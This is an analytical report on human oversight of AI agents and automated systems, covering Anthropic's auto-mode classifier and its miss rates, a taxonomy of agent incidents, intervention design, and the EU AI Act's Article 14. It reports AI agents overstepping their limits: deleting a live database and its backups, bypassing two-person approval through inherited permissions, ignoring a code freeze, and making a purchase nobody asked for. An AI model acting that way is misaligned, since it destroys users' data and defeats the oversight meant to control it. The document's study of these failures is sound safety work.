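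The figures are weaker evidence about whether interruptions prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons mostly concern quality and speed. More experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction no matter who is supervising.

Users also need time to interrupt an agent. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest lasted over 45 minutes, too long to watch closely throughout. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. A user would have had to notice the command, understand it and press stop in less time than a Level 3 car gives its driver to take over. According to Bainbridge's advice, protection against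 a failure that fast has to be automatic.

Agents can also interrupt themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the model recognises its own uncertainty, but Yue's agent had lost the instruction that would have given it a reason to ask.

### An automatic reviewer

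On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, file reads go ahead, as do edits within the project, which the user can review and reverse later. A second AI model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised.

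The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task. The approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The classifier did far better than the testers on the commands planted in the August experiment. It blocked 937 of 1,053, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both. If the two had missed commands independently, about 100 would have got past both (1,053 × 0.110 × 0.864). Adding one of these testers after the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, provided that the tester stayed as alert as before, which automation bias gives reason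 to doubt.

Real mistakes are harder to catch. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. When the classifier missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

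Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in users and tasks may explain some of the gap.

The change gives users fewer prompts to review but makes each one harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. When a prompt appears, it may follow several blocked actions that the user never saw. People might read it more carefully because it is unusual, or approve it because they have lost track of the work. Anthropic could test which happens by repeating its experiment with dangerous commands planted only in these rare prompts. The result matters because Anthropic still recommends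 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for patterns across many products by sorting 695 documented incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. An incident could belong to more than one kind. They coded 242 incidents as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed.

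| Stage | Failure | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| | Users cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | Users cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond the task | 261 | 91 |
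| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| | The error is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Old permissions extend to new purposes | 44 | 28 |
| | Users become dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

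Lemkin's code freeze is an example of a user being unable to limit an agent, and Yue's inbox is an example of a failed stop. High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of the collection but 90% of those in which people saw the error too late. This fits the PocketOS case, but the counts can't show how common any failure is because they depend on what journalists and volunteers reported. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so newer products may explain part of the difference between the two percentages. The search was also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 records it had passed over and found that 23 were relevant, although none needed a thirteenth category.

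The same model can fail harmlessly or disastrously depending on how someone has set it up. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only had permission to search, it would have returned a list. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the model's capabilities.

Even a sound approval requirement can fail if an agent's permissions let it skip the step. At Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

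Wang and colleagues conclude that users need ways to limit an agent before it acts, stop it while it acts and reverse what it has done. Most of the products in their incidents gave users few options between letting the agent run and switching it off.

### A stop that lets the work continue

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. By contrast, an emergency stop ends the process, and reconfiguring the system changes it permanently.

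Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees small children coming can pause the car until they have passed. The driver can also take over the steering for a while, or make the car turn further from a tree this time only. With an email agent, the equivalents would be pausing the deletions, sorting some of the messages by hand, or excluding one sender for the rest of the job.

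The interface has to show the user the relevant part of the process, suggest possible interventions and make them quick to start, finish and revise. It must also show when the automation has resumed, to guard against mode confusion. Herrmann adds that users should rarely need to intervene. If they routinely have to, the organisation should replace or reconfigure the AI.

This is a design concept with worked examples, and Herrmann doesn't test whether people intervene in time. The concept suits processes that are slow enough to pause. For a single irreversible action, the designer has to add a delay before it happens. An agent could hold each outgoing email for a minute, which gives the user a time budget like the one a driver has before taking over from an automated car.

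### Five requirements and their tests

The requirements below state these ideas in a form an engineer can check. The limits are invented and do not come from Herrmann or from Wang and colleagues.

| Matter | Illustrative requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent shall have its own account. While the user has asked only for suggestions, that account shall be unable to change, delete or send anything. | Order the agent to delete a file, then repeat the order after compaction. Every attempt shall fail. |
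| Preview | Before an irreversible action, or one that affects more than 20 items, the screen shall show what will change and whether the user can restore it. | Plant dangerous previews early in a session and after 50 prompts. Users shall reject at least 90% in both cases. |
| Stop | A stop button on every device that can instruct the agent shall block all new actions within two seconds, without relying on the model to read a message. | Press it at random moments in 299 large jobs, some with a full context window. It shall work every time. |
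| State after a stop | The screen shall list what the agent has finished and what it has not. The agent shall stay paused until the user resumes it. | Ask users what has changed and whether the agent is still working, and compare their answers with the log. |
| Restoration | The owner shall be able to restore the data within 30 minutes, losing at most one hour of later work, from a backup that the agent cannot delete. | Every month, let the agent's account try to delete the backup, then restore a copy of the data and compare the records. |

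The two-second limit makes a large difference to a job like Yue's. If an agent moves four emails a second to the trash, the user has eight more to recover after a two-second stop, but 240 more if they need a minute to reach another computer.

The number of stop-button trials is calculated in the same way as the 299 nurses for the infusion pump, but a computer can run the trials overnight. Engineers should repeat them whenever the model or the compaction method changes.

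Restoration needs a realistic rehearsal because having a backup doesn't guarantee that the data can be recovered. PocketOS had backups, but the same access key let the agent delete both them and the database. The limit on lost work addresses rollbacks like Replit's, which can recover the data but erase everything the user has done since the restore point.

The preview requirement is the most likely to fail because it depends on a person noticing something. Anthropic's testers would have to improve from 13.6% to 90%. Fewer prompts and clearer wording should help, but if the planted previews show that users still approve dangerous actions, the designers should stop relying on approval for those actions. For example, they could remove an email agent's permission to send messages and have it save every message as a draft. The user would then have to open and send each draft, which takes longer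 than clicking "approve" and puts the text and the recipient's name on the screen.

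## The European Union's legal requirement for human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires makers of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk to design each system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These makers will have less freedom than the maker of a coding agent, who can largely decide how users approve, stop and undo what the agent does. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Its five paragraphs apply equally to a hospital, a bank and a school, whereas the UN's vehicle regulations set limits in seconds and newtons for one kind of machine.

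### Which systems the law covers

Under the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. In the first case, the AI must be a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must require an outside assessment. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and parts of education. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

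The Act would treat the machines in the earlier cases quite differently:

| System | How Article 14 affects it |
|---|---|
| Insulin pump, mammogram software | Directly, as medical devices, if they need an outside assessment |
| Warehouse truck | Indirectly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. |
| Cars and aircraft | Indirectly. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for these sectors. |
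| Coding agent | Not at all, unless its provider intends it for a listed use such as screening job applicants |

A company cannot avoid the rules by putting a person in charge of the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

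Providers can exempt a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk classification if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption, because people may follow a system that its provider intended only as support, and the Act's duty on automation bias applies only to systems classed as high-risk.

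### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 lists five abilities that the provider must give the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A nurse overseeing an insulin pump would need to know, for example, that the pump cannot distinguish a leaking line from a patient who needs more insulin. The Act does not specify what share of anomalies a nurse should detect, or how quickly.

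Human overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the law's history to explain why it names only this one.

Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A radiologist who mistakes the software's score for the probability of cancer has misinterpreted the output. A provider cannot meet this requirement simply by adding a heatmap, since experiments with heatmaps had mixed results.

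The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Whether a person can do this depends on the workplace as well as the software. For example, if a bank lets a loan officer accept the AI's recommendation with one click but requires a manager's signature to reject it, the officer can still override the AI but has a reason not to.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene, or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement matters most for machines that cannot safely just stop, such as an insulin pump, which needs a fallback delivery rate as well as a stop button. The Act sets no time limit for reaching the safe state.

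The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate, and those uses include many of the cases where a false match could do the most harm.

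### Provider and deployer

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's obligations.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
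|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Builds them in or specifies them | Follows the instructions for use |
| People | Enables them to do the five things above | Chooses people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Problems in use | Receives the deployer's reports | Monitors the system, suspends it if it may present a risk, and reports serious incidents immediately |
| Logs | Designs the system to produce them | Keeps those under its control for at least six months |

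Some bad oversight results from a mismatch between how a provider tests a system and how a deployer uses it. Suppose a provider tests its recruitment software with recruiters who spend two minutes on each application, but an employer expects its own recruiters to review 100 an hour, or one every 36 seconds. The provider never tested that pace, and Article 26 requires the employer to give its recruiters "necessary support" but does not limit their workload.

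Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the deployer controls workload, staffing and working conditions. They argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes of automation bias that they control. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it.

### Dates that moved

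Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed changes in 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The stated reasons include late standards and unprepared national authorities.

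Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage the provider from improving a poor stop button, if the redesign might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

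The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 separately imposes a more demanding duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems.

### Turning the law into something testable

The phrase "effectively overseen" is too vague to check easily, and the EU expects harmonised standards to supply the detail. The Commission requests a standard, European standards bodies write it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may choose another method, but has to justify it.

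The standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists an earlier version that combined human oversight with logging and transparency. DIN, the German standards body, published the separate draft on oversight on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The standard gives providers no legal protection until the standards bodies finish it and the Commission publishes its reference.

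The contents list from DIN shows that the draft covers several matters Article 14 leaves out, including how much time people have to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload, which left Waymo's taxis waiting during the San Francisco power cut. The draft also distinguishes three types of oversight: reviewing results afterwards (as when a hospital audits the flags its radiologists accepted), responding to alerts (as with the insulin pump), and monitoring continuously (as in a Level 2 car).

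The draft also has separate clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". The testing clause could matter more than anything in Article 14 if the final version requires tests with the intended users and a limit on their errors. It would change little if it only advised providers to consider testing. The standard may also be less useful to deployers, since BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

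### Three kinds of evidence about automation bias

For example, a company might use software that recommends which job applicants to interview. The software's provider could show an inspector a warning in the manual, a record of recruiters' training, or a measured error rate.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Whether the Act requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the manual | The provider told its customers about automation bias. | The provider must enable awareness somehow, and a warning is the cheapest way to claim this. |
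| Training record | The recruiters attended a course and perhaps passed a quiz. | The deployer must choose people with the necessary training, but the Act sets no hours, content or test. |
| Measured error rate | How often recruiters follow wrong recommendations | Not expressly. Oversight must be effective, but the Act gives no method and no limit. |

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a choice between testing compliance with checklists and testing it with experiments. An auditor can quickly tick "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received adequate training", but neither item shows that the overseer catches errors. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice after the fact.

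An experiment would plant wrong recommendations, as researchers did with mammograms. Suppose the job requires a particular licence, and the software recommends rejecting some applicants who plainly hold it. Recruiters working without the software mistakenly reject 10% of these applicants, and those who see the wrong recommendation reject 20%. This 10-percentage-point difference measures the harm done by the wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the provider would need about 200 judgements in each group, such as 20 recruiters judging ten planted cases each. It would need more in practice, because judgements by the same recruiter are not independent.

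The provider should also count how often recruiters reject correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might otherwise make overseers so suspicious that they overrule the AI when it is right. Those mistakes would harm both the employer and the applicants.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive and need specialists, that the results may not carry over to another workplace, and that nobody has settled whether to repeat the tests after each software update or change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. For recruitment software, 400 judgements at two minutes each would take about 13 hours of recruiters' time, plus the work of designing and analysing the test. That seems a modest amount of work for a product that may screen thousands of people.

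Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone should not be enough. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider that never checks whether its measures worked has not met the standard. Their argument is persuasive, but awareness of automation bias does not guarantee better performance. Planted errors lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan despite their AI training. A provider could prove that every recruiter knows about automation bias while the recruiters keep following wrong recommendations.

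It would also be difficult to prove a violation afterwards. One bad decision does not show bias, since the recruiter might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time of each decision. If a recruiter accepted 300 recommendations in 15 minutes, or one every three seconds, an expert could reasonably conclude that the recruiter was not reviewing them.

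Calculating an overseer's error rate requires first deciding which answers were correct, but some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 ÷ 0.40), so the system has missed its target, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer may reasonably judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context.

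### Can people do what the law expects?

The best-known criticism of such laws, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, predates the AI Act. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight they require. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk estimates for criminal defendants and loan applicants could not reliably judge how accurate the estimates were. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors blame the people overseeing them.

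For some tasks, later evidence supports the first part of the argument. Anthropic's testers approved some dangerous commands, and British readers missed some cancers when using AI. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then submit its justification and evidence to democratic review.

Laux and Ruschemeier add an argument from data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice examined whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. A company could therefore follow Articles 14 and 26 and still be making what the court considers an automated decision.

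Defenders of Article 14 can reply that human oversight is only one of the law's safeguards. Other articles require accuracy, robustness and risk management, and oversight deals particularly with the risks that remain. While the law was being written, the European Parliament recognised that keeping a person in the loop would not always be feasible, and called for safety by design as well. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that lawmakers may prefer some human error to letting machines take over decisions.

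The defenders' best evidence is that people's performance depends on the task and the design. Pipkorn's test drivers, for example, all avoided a crash when the car asked them to take over. Langer and colleagues likewise treat oversight as something designers and employers can improve through the interface, staff selection and training, and working conditions.

This reply refutes the claim that human oversight can never work, but it does not show that any particular arrangement does. Green's demand for evidence before use and the defenders' faith in good design are both reasons to test each arrangement with real users. If the final standard does not require such a test, Green's criticism will apply to every product whose provider offers only a warning and a training record.

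### Deriving oversight requirements for generative AI

Even with a good standard, somebody has to write the requirements for each product. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for software built on generative AI. The method is meant to identify responsibility gaps, where the person who is supposed to answer for a result lacks the control or information to do so.

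Their example is an assistant that reviews contracts for a law firm. It flags risky clauses and proposes changes, a paralegal checks the proposals, and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The analysis has four steps:

1. Describe the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. Both are low here, and a mistake could be costly.
2. Describe each person's authority and how they interact with the system. The paralegal approves individual changes, while the senior lawyer monitors the process.
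3. Compare the system with each role to find gaps. The paralegal has to approve changes without being able to trace the reasons for them. The senior lawyer supervises a process that nobody clearly owns.
4. Turn each gap into requirements by setting a goal, assigning it to a person or the software, and asking what could prevent them from achieving it.

To address the paralegal's gap, the assistant must show its sources, its confidence and a short explanation for each change, and the paralegal must check that the evidence is adequate before approving it. The assistant must also keep detailed logs, which the senior lawyer must audit periodically. A reusable table lists typical gaps for 20 combinations of system and role as a starting point for analysts.

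Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each person wrote requirements for two hospital systems, one using an ordinary goal-based method and the other using that method with the new analysis added. Two experts scored each set of requirements out of five without knowing which method had produced it.

| Quality | Ordinary method | With the new analysis |
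|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Links between gaps and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Traceable steps of reasoning | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The new analysis made the requirements more consistent and easier to trace to a gap, but hardly more complete. It added only about a minute and a half to a task of roughly half an hour. Participants preferred it, rating its overall effectiveness 4.33 out of 5 on average. However, the questionnaire asked them to agree or disagree that the new approach was better, which may have encouraged agreement. Participants used the ordinary method first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

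The experts judged only documents. Nobody built the hospital systems or tested whether doctors would catch the systems' errors. The requirements in the contract example have a similar weakness. The paralegal decides what counts as "adequate evidence," so an auditor could not tell whether the check worked. The firm could make the requirement testable by taking 400 ordinary changes, adding 20 that their cited sources do not support, and requiring paralegals to reject at least 18 of the 20. These figures are invented, and the firm would need to set its own based on how much damage a missed error in a contract could do.
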